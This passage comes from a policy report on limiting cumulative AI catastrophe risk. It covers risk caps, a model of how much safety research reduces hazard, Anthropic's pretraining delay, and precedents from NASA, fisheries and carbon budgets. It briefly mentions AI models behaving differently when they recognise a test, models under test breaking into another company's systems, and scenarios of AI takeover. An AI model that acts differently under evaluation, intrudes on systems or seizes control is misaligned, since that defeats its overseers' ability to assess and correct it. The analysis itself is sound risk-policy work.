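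*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that when harms are rare and extreme, a developer can grow slightly but steadily more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. The developer can remain just optimistic enough to continue, even though society would want to stop if it held the same belief. Under a simple tax on development, society's losses in this situation have no limit. A fixed maximum on development prevents this, and the regulator should raise it only in response to its own evidence, not because the developer has become more confident.

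Their 2026 paper gives more weight to years without serious harm. It calls the 2023 open letter that sought a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, since the absence of harm so far is weak evidence of safety. The paper's June 2026 revision also came a month before the OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems.

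A regulator can learn things from small failures that it cannot learn from a catastrophe, but each small failure spends some of the allowance because it could have grown into a catastrophe. The smaller that chance is, the more the regulator can learn from small failures before the allowance runs out.

Suppose again that the hazard is either 0.05 or 0.15 points per unit of activity. If one near miss in 100,000 becomes a catastrophe, a tenth of a unit of activity will produce about 5 near misses if the hazard is low and 15 if it is high. A regulator could usually tell from the count which hazard it faced, and the activity would use no more than 0.015 points of the allowance. If one near miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, getting the same evidence takes ten units of activity and uses between 0.5 and 1.5 points, which is at least the whole remainder.

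Nobody knows how often a near miss with AI would become a catastrophe, and more use will not reveal this unless some failures escalate partway. Counting near misses can still help compare models, for example by showing that one has them three times as often as another.

### What waiting, research and use can each reveal

Waiting on its own mainly reveals delayed harm from past development, and new activity in the meantime makes that harm harder to trace to its source. Waiting also reveals how institutions adapt to existing models, but little about models that nobody has built.

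Research can reveal more for less risk, but it answers some questions better than others. According to Gans, laboratory results carry over when the process under study works the same way outside, as with many drugs and physical products, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. By that standard, a laboratory is a reasonable place to test whether a model can help design a pathogen or will attack a computer network when told to stop, but a poor place to learn how many people would try to misuse the model or how rival companies and armies would react to it.

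An AI model may also recognise a laboratory test and behave differently, a problem that most drug trials do not have. Researchers can learn about the next model only by testing weaker ones, which may mislead them if danger appears suddenly, or by building it, which means taking the risk they are trying to assess. Isolating the new model while they study it reduces the danger but does not remove it.

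Releasing a model shows how people and models behave in conditions researchers didn't think to create. It is the best source of evidence on misuse, on failures that happen once in millions of runs, and on whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Most of that evidence comes early in a release, provided that someone is monitoring it. Once a failure rate is well measured, adding another hundred million users greatly increases exposure while teaching us very little.

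A regulator could therefore weigh what we would learn from each activity against its risk. A monitored trial with a capable model might deserve some of the allowance even if its direct benefits are small. The argument from learning does not support an unmonitored wide release, or a training run whose results the developer keeps secret from the people who set the limit. It also does not support a pause during which nobody does the research, unless the main worry is harm that past development has already set in motion.

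## Can a limit on danger be promised when nobody knows how well safety research works?

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for US regulation. Three restrict what companies do: halting improvements to the most capable models, reserving most computing power for customers and published safety research, or banning the use of recent models in AI research. The remaining option limits the danger itself, and it comes closest of all the 2026 proposals to a rule for spending a risk allowance.

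### A cap on monthly risk

Under this option, several outside organisations would have the same access to each company as its employees have. They would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period causes an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the average to stay under a cap, for example 1 percent a month. A company near the cap would have to slow down or reduce the risk of its work, perhaps by switching to safer but less efficient algorithms. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster.

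In the worked example behind the 1 percent figure, companies going at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The cap reduces that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. The AI Futures Project writes that, divided among three companies, this is roughly 1 percent a month each.

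A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is 0.95 percent per company per month when spread over three companies and 18 months. But the cap works partly by making development take longer. If development took 30 months, the average would have to fall to 0.57 percent to keep the total probability at 40 percent. If the three companies each ran at 1 percent a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 59 percent.

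The example is also based on how low the US could push the risk without losing its lead, whereas an allowance depends on how much risk the benefits justify. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense. Three companies at the cap would use up the mean remainder of 0.5 percent in about five days.

According to a footnote to the calculation, it is hard to say when an irreversible takeover has happened, because AI would probably gain power in many small steps. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the ability to intervene. Early markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, are more useful but vaguer, and people may not agree on them. Assessors who used different markers would be estimating different risks.

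The government's choice of average also matters, because if assessors disagree as widely as the two groups of forecasters did, a company could be over the cap by an ordinary average and well under it by a geometric mean.

The AI Futures Project has its own doubts about the scheme. It needs competent assessors who can put numbers on the risk, and the existing outside review that the Project cites contains no such estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could also use the scheme to punish a company it disliked, since bias in a judgement about risk is hard to prove. Limits on computing power are cruder, but cheating on them is easier to detect.

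By November the group's blog had published an argument against this kind of regulation for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a version in which companies must convince auditors that each model is safe. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous and the pressure to continue would be strong. This objection applies at least as strongly to a numerical cap, because an assessor who cannot tell whether a model is safe cannot tell a 0.5 percent risk from a 2 percent risk either. Westover also objects that dangerous releases are only one source of risk, but this is a weaker argument against the August proposal, which covers everything a company does.

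In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Auditors could check such a limit more easily than a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but they could not tell from it how much of the risk allowance society was spending. Larsen and Dean also think the extra year would most likely be too little to prevent a takeover.

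### Two promises and one unknown

Even with perfect measurement, companies might be unable to stay under a cap. Gan studies a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

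In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0 for AI that automates coding to 1 for AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against the dangers of every later model. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the rate at which capability rises. Knowledge multiplies both hazards by e^(−S), so each increase of ln 2 in S halves them.

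Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the 75 and 40 percent in the worked example, also assuming that the regulation has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start. To lower the cumulative hazard from 1.386 at full speed to 0.51, each month of safety research at its usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Productivity, a, equals 1 at this fitted value and 0.5 if the same research produces half as much knowledge.

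The scenario's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The regulator must choose a rule before learning the value of a, so a promise is a guarantee only if it holds for every value the regulator cannot rule out.

### The least that safety research must achieve

A few steps show when no rule can keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. By the time development ends, at date T, safety knowledge must therefore be at least

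S(T) ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times.

Knowledge can grow only so fast. Moving all computing power into safety research would increase its share twentyfold, from 5 to 100 percent, but learning would speed up only 2.74 times. This is because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. The fastest possible growth is then 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, or 0.236a in general. Reaching 4.05 takes at least

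T ≥ 4.05 / (0.236a) ≈ 17.2 / a months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The two promises are compatible only if 17.2 / a is at most 30, so

a ≥ 17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57.

If productivity is half the fitted value, the research alone takes more than 34 months, and no pause, slowdown or change in the order of work would let the developer keep both promises. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that safety research uses all the computing power throughout, leaving none for developing the final model. In one simulation, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling finishes 12 months late at the fitted productivity and about 33 months late at half of it.

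The same formula shows that an error in the hazard matters less than an equal error in productivity. Suppose the final model is ten times as dangerous as assumed. This adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the knowledge required, and the minimum time rises from 17.2 to 27 months, which is still within the limit. If safety research is ten times less productive, the minimum is 172 months. (These two cases apply Gan's formula and do not appear in the paper.)

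That comparison assumes that every halving of the hazard takes the same amount of research. If researchers fix the easiest problems first, later halvings will take more research, and a more dangerous final model will be much harder to make safe. There is little evidence either way, because no one has measured even one halving of the risk of catastrophe.

### Learning first, then catching up

Gan also gives a policy that satisfies both promises if productivity is high enough. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows the full-speed path one year late.

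Capability research takes a smaller share of computing power in the second phase because the total keeps growing during the first. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much. At full speed, capability research would have used half of the original amount. The same work now takes one eighth of the larger amount, and the other seven eighths go to safety research.

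This policy, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the first year produces 1.96 units of safety knowledge and the next 18 months produce 2.78. The total of 4.74 is more than the 4.05 in the earlier calculation because capability is still rising at the end. The step hazard then equals the state hazard, so the developer has to halve the hazard once more. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, it is an open question whether any policy can keep both promises.

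The policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity and 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69, compared with 75 percent for full speed at the fitted productivity. The ceiling alone protects much less, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than full speed. The policy does better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months and reaches it only at the end. A society that wants to keep within an allowance should therefore limit cumulative hazard directly.

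The loss falls on customers, who get no service for 30 months and so lose everything the models would have provided in the first two years. Over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services, because most of that value comes in the later years, when models are much better and computing power is more plentiful. These figures exclude the benefit of surviving to use the services.

A regulator that knows more about the productivity of safety research can keep risk under the ceiling with less loss of service to customers. If it can rule out productivity below the fitted value, the version of the policy that gives up the least service needs only 7.5 months of learning and loses 4.1 percent of services over five years. However, at the fitted productivity this version leaves a total risk of 8 percent, four times the 2 percent left by the version that gives up more service.

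Learning first works well only if lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted value. Stronger models might also make safety research more productive. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause when half the knowledge becomes obsolete and productivity triples as capability rises. Pausing at once cuts the risk from 75 to 30 percent, and waiting until month 9.2 cuts it to 27 percent. Neither pause keeps the hazard under the scenario's ceiling.

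### How sure would a regulator have to be?

The guarantee requires a lower bound on productivity, not just a best guess. Suppose a regulator's beliefs about productivity are lognormal, with the fitted value as the median. To be 95 percent confident that productivity is at least 0.69, the regulator must put at most a 5 percent chance on the true value being less than the median divided by 1.45.

Earlier examples used a lognormal hazard whose 95th percentile was ten times the median. If the productivity of safety research is equally uncertain, there is about a 34 percent chance that no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline, and about a 60 percent chance that learn-then-replay can. Promising both would therefore be misleading. A regulator could keep the ceiling and accept that development might take far longer than planned, or keep the deadline and accept an unknown risk.

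A limit on the share of computing power, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, in effect fixes when each level of capability arrives and lets the risk vary with how productive safety research turns out to be. That may be more honest than promising a limit on risk if the regulator knows almost nothing about that productivity, but a society that has set a risk allowance still wouldn't know whether it was staying within it.

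### The numbers are judgements

The 75 percent, the 40 percent, the 18 months and the year's lead all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which describes itself as highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan chose other inputs, such as the returns to extra computing power, for illustration. The formulas show what follows from these judgements but do not make them more reliable.

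Many forecasters would start from a much lower risk than 75 percent. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion. The minimum productivities stay at 0.57 and 0.69, because the final model is still 57 times as dangerous as each new ceiling allows. A lower starting risk therefore does not make it easier to promise a ceiling lowered in proportion.

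It does make a fixed allowance easier to stay within. The last two columns of the table scale the learn-then-replay results to each starting risk, a calculation that is not in the paper.

| Risk at full speed | Industry ceiling, hazard per month | Risk left at productivity 0.69 | Risk left at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 2% |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 0.15% |
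| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 0.07% |

With a remainder of 0.5 percent, a society that started at 75 percent would overspend even at the fitted productivity. One that started at 10 percent would overspend at a productivity of 0.69 but not at the fitted value. Only a society that started at 5 percent would stay within the remainder at both productivities.

The length of development affects feasibility less than it affects the value customers lose by waiting. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the two minimum productivities fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers wait 48 months for service and lose 43 percent of its five-year value.

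The model makes the promises look easier to keep by leaving out any danger after the final level of capability and assuming that developers obey the rules. However, its deadline may be too strict, because an agreement with China could allow many more months of research. With 60 months instead of 30, the minimum productivity in the first calculation would fall from 0.57 to 0.29.

### A delay without an allowance

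On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

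In the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks because it wanted a "higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay. In the quoted passage, he does not say how much risk the company would accept, how much risk the delay should remove, or why six weeks was the right length. He calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

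It looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, probably a slight underestimate. The delay is short because other research and development continues while pretraining waits. At the fitted productivity in Gan's scenario, two to three extra days of safety research at the usual level would remove less than 1 percent of later hazard. This estimate excludes any benefit from the employees who changed jobs and from better security, either of which could matter more than the delay.

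Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that if companies kept to 14 days throughout, the waits would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

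*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that people can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement. They disagree partly about how productive safety research will be. But neither says how small a risk would count as very small, so they may also have different limits in mind.

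## How do other fields spend a limit they cannot measure well?

Several other fields have set numerical limits on harms they could estimate only roughly. NASA limits how much radiation an astronaut may receive in a career. US agencies limit how many whales and seals people may kill by accident, and how much fish a fleet may catch. Climate scientists calculate how much more carbon dioxide countries can emit before warming passes 1.5°C. Their margins for uncertainty differ widely. NASA used to require 97.5 percent confidence that an astronaut's risk was within the limit, while fishery managers may accept almost an even chance of overfishing.

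### Astronauts: the same 3 percent, three times the dose

From 1995 until 2022, NASA limited the added risk of fatal cancer from space radiation to 3 percent over an astronaut's career. This limit closely resembles a catastrophe allowance, because it capped a total probability and counted every earlier flight. NASA knows the dose fairly well because astronauts wear dosimeters, but it does not know how dangerous each unit of dose is, which corresponds to the hazard per unit of activity. Much of the evidence comes from about 80,000 survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received a different kind of radiation. *A Proposed Change to Astronaut Exposures Limits Is a Giant Leap Backwards* (Cucinotta, Schimmerling and colleagues, 2021) points out that there are no human data on cancer from the heavy ions in cosmic rays.

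NASA's rule required the risk to stay below 3 percent "at a 95 percent confidence level". The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) explains that this meant the 97.5th percentile. NASA varied the inputs of its cancer model within ranges its experts considered plausible, and required all but the worst 2.5 percent of the results to fall below 3 percent. In practice, NASA used an administrative limit of 1 percent.

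One projection in the report shows how many missions the margin ruled out. For a 40-year-old woman on a 180-day lunar mission, the estimated risk of a fatal cancer is 0.82 percent, with a range from 0.24 to 3.0 percent. This single mission would have used up her career limit under the old rule, but she could make three if the limit were applied to the central estimate.

The old rule also allowed women less time in space than men, because women's estimated risk per unit of dose is higher. The permitted career dose ranged from about 180 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. NASA wanted all astronauts to have the same opportunities, so the revised standard it approved in January 2022 sets one limit for everybody (NASA, 2022). NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2022) gives that limit as 600 mSv, the dose at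 which a 35-year-old woman's average estimated risk reaches 3 percent, calculated with a cancer model from 2012.

NASA could have treated astronauts equally without loosening its dose limits. As the National Academies point out, it could have kept the 97.5th percentile and applied the 35-year-old woman's limit to everyone. That would have left her permitted dose unchanged and lowered older men's. Switching from the percentile to the average raised the permitted dose about threefold for her and by about half for a 55-year-old man, while the official risk limit remained 3 percent. A society with a 1 percent AI risk allowance could likewise triple its spending of that allowance by changing how it handles uncertainty, and many people would not notice because the stated allowance would still be 1 percent.

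The National Academies committee supported the switch. It considered an average more stable and easier to understand than a percentile far out in the tail. It also acknowledged that accepting more risk seems to conflict with NASA's duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

Francis Cucinotta, who developed the 2012 model, opposed the change. He and his colleagues argue that the margin had protected astronauts against later upward revisions of the risk and had given NASA a reason to pay for research. They add that newer versions of the model suggest the risk at 600 mSv could be much higher than 3 percent. If they are right, a further weakness of the new limit is that it is a fixed dose, which stays the same until NASA revises the standard, even if new evidence shows that each unit of dose is more dangerous.

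NASA's 3 percent limit is out of date. Advisers chose it in 1989 because it was close to the lifetime risk of a fatal accident in industries such as farming and construction. Those industries have since become much safer, but NASA has kept the figure.

It is hard to tell how well either rule has worked. Many astronauts who have lived on space stations have an estimated risk approaching 1 percent, but too few people have flown to check such estimates against actual deaths. A mission to Mars will be a harder test, because it would expose the crew to about 1,070 mSv and give a 40-year-old woman an estimated 5.1 percent risk of fatal cancer. NASA can waive the limit for such a mission. Cucinotta and colleagues object that a limit the employer can waive is not a limit, and that only an independent body should be able to grant an exception. The first claim is overstated, since a waiver at least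 forces NASA to make the decision openly. The second is stronger in the case of AI, because astronauts volunteer for the risk and most people exposed to an AI catastrophe would not have volunteered.

### Whales and seals: a margin tuned by simulation

Since 1994, US law has set a yearly limit on the number of animals that human activities may remove from each population of marine mammals, for instance through entanglement in fishing gear. Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give the formula:

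limit = N_min × ½R_max × F_r.

N_min is a deliberately low estimate of the population, R_max is the fastest the population can grow, and F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, with a default of 0.1 for endangered species.

Regulators set N_min at the 20th percentile of the population estimate. Suppose two whale populations are each estimated at 10,000 animals, and both have a maximum growth rate of 4 percent and a recovery factor of 0.5. The survey of the first has a standard error of 20 percent, so N_min is about 8,470 and the limit is 85 deaths a year. The survey of the second has a standard error of 80 percent, so N_min is about 5,530 and the limit is 55. The more precise survey raises the limit by about half, so a fishing industry close to its limit has a reason to want precise surveys.

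Wade (1998), in *Calculating Limits to the Allowable Human-Caused Mortality of Cetaceans and Pinnipeds*, explains where the 20th percentile comes from. Wade simulated whale and seal populations that lost exactly the permitted number of animals each year, and looked for a percentile at which at least 95 percent of the populations met two goals. A population that began at its most productive size had to be at least that large after 20 years, and one that began at 30 percent of its natural maximum had to recover to its most productive size within 100 years. The 20th percentile met both goals. Wade then added plausible errors, such as surveys that consistently counted too many animals, and the rule still worked with a recovery factor of 0.5.

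The 20th percentile gives only 80 percent confidence that a population is as large as assumed. It can still lead to a 95 percent success rate because the formula leaves part of the population's growth untouched, later surveys correct earlier ones, and the animals reproduce. Wade chose the margin for its long-term results rather than the confidence it gives in any one estimate.

Percentiles from different rules are hard to compare because they can apply to different quantities. According to Ralston et al. (2011), the International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for baleen whales near the 40th percentile of the calculated catch limit. US regulators use the 20th percentile of the estimated number of animals, so the commission's higher percentile is not necessarily less cautious.

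The simulations also assume that people obey the limit. In the US, exceeding it requires regulators to act but does not automatically close a fishery. Wade's results therefore show that the rule is well designed, but not that it has protected every population.

### Fish: a chosen chance of being wrong

Fishery scientists estimate an overfishing limit, the catch above which a stock is being overfished. Managers then set the permitted catch somewhat lower. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Annual catch limits and other management thresholds* describes the usual method on the US west coast. The council chooses P*, the chance it will accept that the permitted catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. Its scientific advisers supply σ, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If the uncertainty is lognormal,

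permitted catch = overfishing limit × e^(zσ),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that has a probability of P* below it. For a P* of 40 percent, z is −0.25. At 50 percent, z is zero and there is no margin, which the council does not allow for groundfish such as rockfish and sole.

The table applies the formula to an estimated overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes. It uses illustrative σ values of 0.5 for a well-known stock and 2 for a poorly known one.

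| Accepted chance of overfishing | Well-known stock, tonnes | Poorly known stock, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 939 | 778 |
| 40% | 881 | 602 |
| 10% | 527 | 77 |

Poor knowledge of the stock reduces the fleet's potential catch by about a third if the council accepts a 40 percent chance of overfishing, and by 85 percent if it accepts only a 10 percent chance. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends mostly on how sure the managers want to be that they are not overfishing, as it does with the confidence limit on an AI hazard.

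The council's advisers have since made the margin grow with time. A report by the US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS 2019) describes new values of σ that are higher overall and rise with each year since the stock was last assessed. The permitted catch therefore shrinks until someone assesses the stock again, especially for poorly known stocks. An AI regulator could do the same, because an estimate of the hazard also becomes less reliable as models change.

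The record of fishery management is mixed, and it does not isolate the effect of these margins. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* lists two proposed reasons for slow progress with depleted stocks. One is scientific uncertainty, and the other is that managers were unable or unwilling to restrict fishing early. A margin addresses only the first. Some global analyses find that scientifically assessed stocks have on average reached or exceeded their targets. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) warn in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that this conclusion depends on how analysts average stocks in very different condition.

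### Carbon: a remainder smaller than its error

In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that from the start of 2026 the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At the current rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last a little over three years. They give budgets for five probabilities of success and leave the choice among them to governments.

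People had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over the decade to 2025, and other gases will probably add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, which causes about 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes. This allows emissions of about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. Countries had emitted 213 billion of these by the end of 2025, and the paper subtracts another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost.

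The uncertainty in any one input is large enough to eliminate the remaining carbon budget. The likely range for past warming runs from 1.0 to 1.5°C, and an error of only 0.1°C changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. How far other greenhouse gases are cut could move it by around 200 billion tonnes either way. But the published probabilities include only uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. When Forster and colleagues include more sources of uncertainty, some budgets for low temperature limits become negative if the chance of staying within the limit must be high. A society that published its remaining AI risk allowance at "95 percent confidence" would need to state which uncertainties that figure included.

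The margin has also grown as a share of the remaining carbon budget. In the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, raising the probability of success from 50 to 67 percent cut the budget by a fifth, from 500 to 400 billion tonnes. According to *International in 2026*, the same step cut the budget at the start of 2025 by more than a third, from 130 to 80 billion tonnes. The budget shrinks as countries emit, but the error in the estimate of past warming does not. An AI allowance with a poor record of past risk would have the same problem as it ran low.

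The central estimate of the remaining carbon budget fell from 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 to about 130 billion at the start of 2026. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of the drop. The other 120 billion or so, almost a quarter of the original budget, was lost because scientists revised their estimates. Most of that revision came from a better understanding of aerosols, pollution particles that cool the planet and are expected to decline.

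Revisions to the estimate can also hide spending. The central estimate of the remaining carbon budget was 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2025 and still 130 billion a year later, although the world had emitted another 42 billion. This was partly because an updated temperature record slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. A change of 0.02°C is enough to offset a year of emissions. If an AI regulator published only the remainder, a revision could hide a year of reckless spending in the same way, so the regulator should report new spending and changes in the estimate separately.

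### The same margins applied to AI

An earlier example had a known remainder of 0.5 percent and an uncertain annual hazard, with a median of 0.05 percentage points and a 95th percentile ten times higher. The table shows how much activity each field's margin would permit in that case. The calculations are illustrative and use only the percentile or average from each rule.

| Source of the margin | Confidence of staying within the allowance | Activity permitted at the present pace |
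|---|---|---|
| Fisheries, accepting a 40 percent chance of overfishing | 60% | 7.0 years |
| Carbon budget for a 67 percent chance of success | 67% | 5.4 years |
| NASA since 2022, using the average risk | 76% | 3.75 years |
| Marine mammals, using the 20th percentile | 80% | 3.1 years |
| NASA before 2022, using the 97.5th percentile | 97.5% | 8 months |

The most permissive margin allows eleven times as much activity as the strictest, partly because the consequences of a mistake differ. A year of overfishing usually reduces catches for a while, whereas an astronaut who develops cancer may die. By that reasoning, NASA's old margin is the best precedent for AI, although NASA gave it up once it conflicted with other aims.

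### Does a fixed margin work best?

Economists have compared fixed rules for fisheries with policies that respond to what the manager believes about the stock. William Reed found in 1979 that a rule called constant escapement is the best policy if the stock grows unpredictably but managers can count it accurately before they set the catch. Under this rule, the fleet always leaves the same number of fish in the sea and catches any excess.

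Fishery managers rarely know the current size of a stock when they set a quota. *On uncertain renewable resource stocks* (Clark and Kirkwood, 1986) models a manager who knows how many fish were left after last year's harvest but has only a probability distribution for how many there are now. *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (Sethi, Costello and colleagues, 2004) recounts that in this model, Reed's policy of constant escapement, which aims to leave the same number of fish after each harvest, is no longer best. For some expected stock sizes the best policy is less cautious than Reed's, and in rare cases it fishes the stock to extinction.

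Sethi and colleagues extend the model to three kinds of error. Growth varies at random, the manager miscounts the stock, and the fleet catches more or less than its quota. Each error can be small (up to 10 percent either way) or large (up to 50 percent). The stock's natural maximum is 100 units. Without errors, the best policy is to close the fishery when the stock is below 47.5 units and otherwise catch only the excess.

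When counting error is large, the best policy allows more fishing after a low count, and less after a high one, than the rule for error-free counts. It closes the fishery only when the count falls below about 30 units, and otherwise permits a catch of roughly 70 percent of the amount above 30. A manager who counts 40 units would therefore permit a catch of about 7, where the error-free rule permits none. The true stock may be well above 40, which would make some fishing worthwhile, and if it is not, a small catch does limited damage. A manager who counts 140 would permit a catch of about 77 instead of 92, because such a high count is probably an overestimate.

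The next table compares this policy with the best constant-escapement rule over 50 years, starting from a full stock. Profit is in arbitrary units.

| Errors | Best policy: profit | Best policy: extinctions | Constant escapement: profit | Constant escapement: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 0% | 506 | 0% |
| Only growth error large | 502 | 0% | 500 | 0% |
| Only counting error large | 439 | 0% | 417 | 2% |
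| All three large | 433 | 0% | 306 | 57% |

When all errors are large, the fixed rule loses almost a third of the profit and wipes out the stock more than half the time, even with its target already raised to 69 units to allow for the errors. Suppose the true stock is 80 units and the manager counts 120. The quota is the count minus the target, or 51, and a fleet that exceeds it by half catches 76, leaving 4. Because the rule still treats each new measurement as accurate, raising the target further to 75 units reduces extinctions only to 43 percent, and it lowers profit slightly.

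This result is evidence against fixed targets but is less relevant to the Pacific council's margins, which scale with the estimated stock. In 2019, a later study by Milad Memarzadeh, Gregory Britten, Boris Worm and Carl Boettiger came closer to testing actual practice by projecting 109 well-surveyed fish stocks from all oceans to the middle of the century. Current practices achieved 55 percent recovery on average, while a method from robotics achieved 85 percent, with higher profits and more resilience to environmental surprises. Under this method, the manager assigns a probability to every possible state of the stock, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the catch that does best given all of them. In the MIT Darwin Project's *Artificial intelligence helps manage global fisheries*, Britten said the analysis demonstrates the benefits of a precautionary approach.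 Tracking probabilities this way can justify a larger catch after a low count, but it can also leave more fish in the sea over time.

The method also helps when managers do not know whether they have already failed. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* describes a study of a Sumatran tiger population that might already be extinct, where the manager can protect its habitat, survey it or do nothing. A society that may have overspent its allowance has a similar choice, and may decide to spend money on finding out whether it has.

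A calculation made for this report shows that the fishery pattern also holds for an uncertain hazard. Two planners start with the same beliefs about the hazard as in the comparison of margins above. An assessor then measures the hazard, with an error as wide as the planners' initial uncertainty. One planner uses only the measurement and adds a fixed margin for its error, while the other combines the measurement with the initial beliefs. Both require 95 percent confidence, and the remainder is again 0.5 percent.

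| Measured hazard, points a year | Activity permitted, measurement alone | Activity permitted, measurement and initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.05 | 1 year | 2.0 years |
| 0.5 | 5 weeks | 7 months |

A planner who combines a new measurement with initial beliefs permits less activity after a reassuring result, and more after an alarming one, than a planner who relies on the measurement alone. Even a measurement that confirms the initial median doubles the permitted activity, because it reduces uncertainty. But these advantages depend on the initial beliefs being roughly right. A planner who began with the sceptical forecasters' estimate would discount an alarming measurement even if it was correct.

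### What AI lacks

Fishery scientists can check their beliefs because they survey the same stock repeatedly. A 50 percent error counts as large in their models, whereas informed forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 170. Next year's cod are also much like this year's, but a company may replace an AI model before anyone finishes estimating how dangerous it is. Counting accident precursors, as in nuclear safety, might eventually provide regular measurements of AI risk.

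Society also cannot restore an AI risk allowance after overspending it, because it can spend more slowly from then on but cannot undo a risk it has already run. Fish and whales reproduce, and Wade's simulations gave depleted populations a century to recover. Countries that exceed a carbon budget could later remove carbon dioxide from the air. Forster and colleagues consider removal roughly symmetrical with emission for small overshoots but less reliable for large ones. Applying the marine mammal rule's 20th percentile to AI would therefore give only the 80 percent confidence in the table, not the 95 percent success rate that Wade found.

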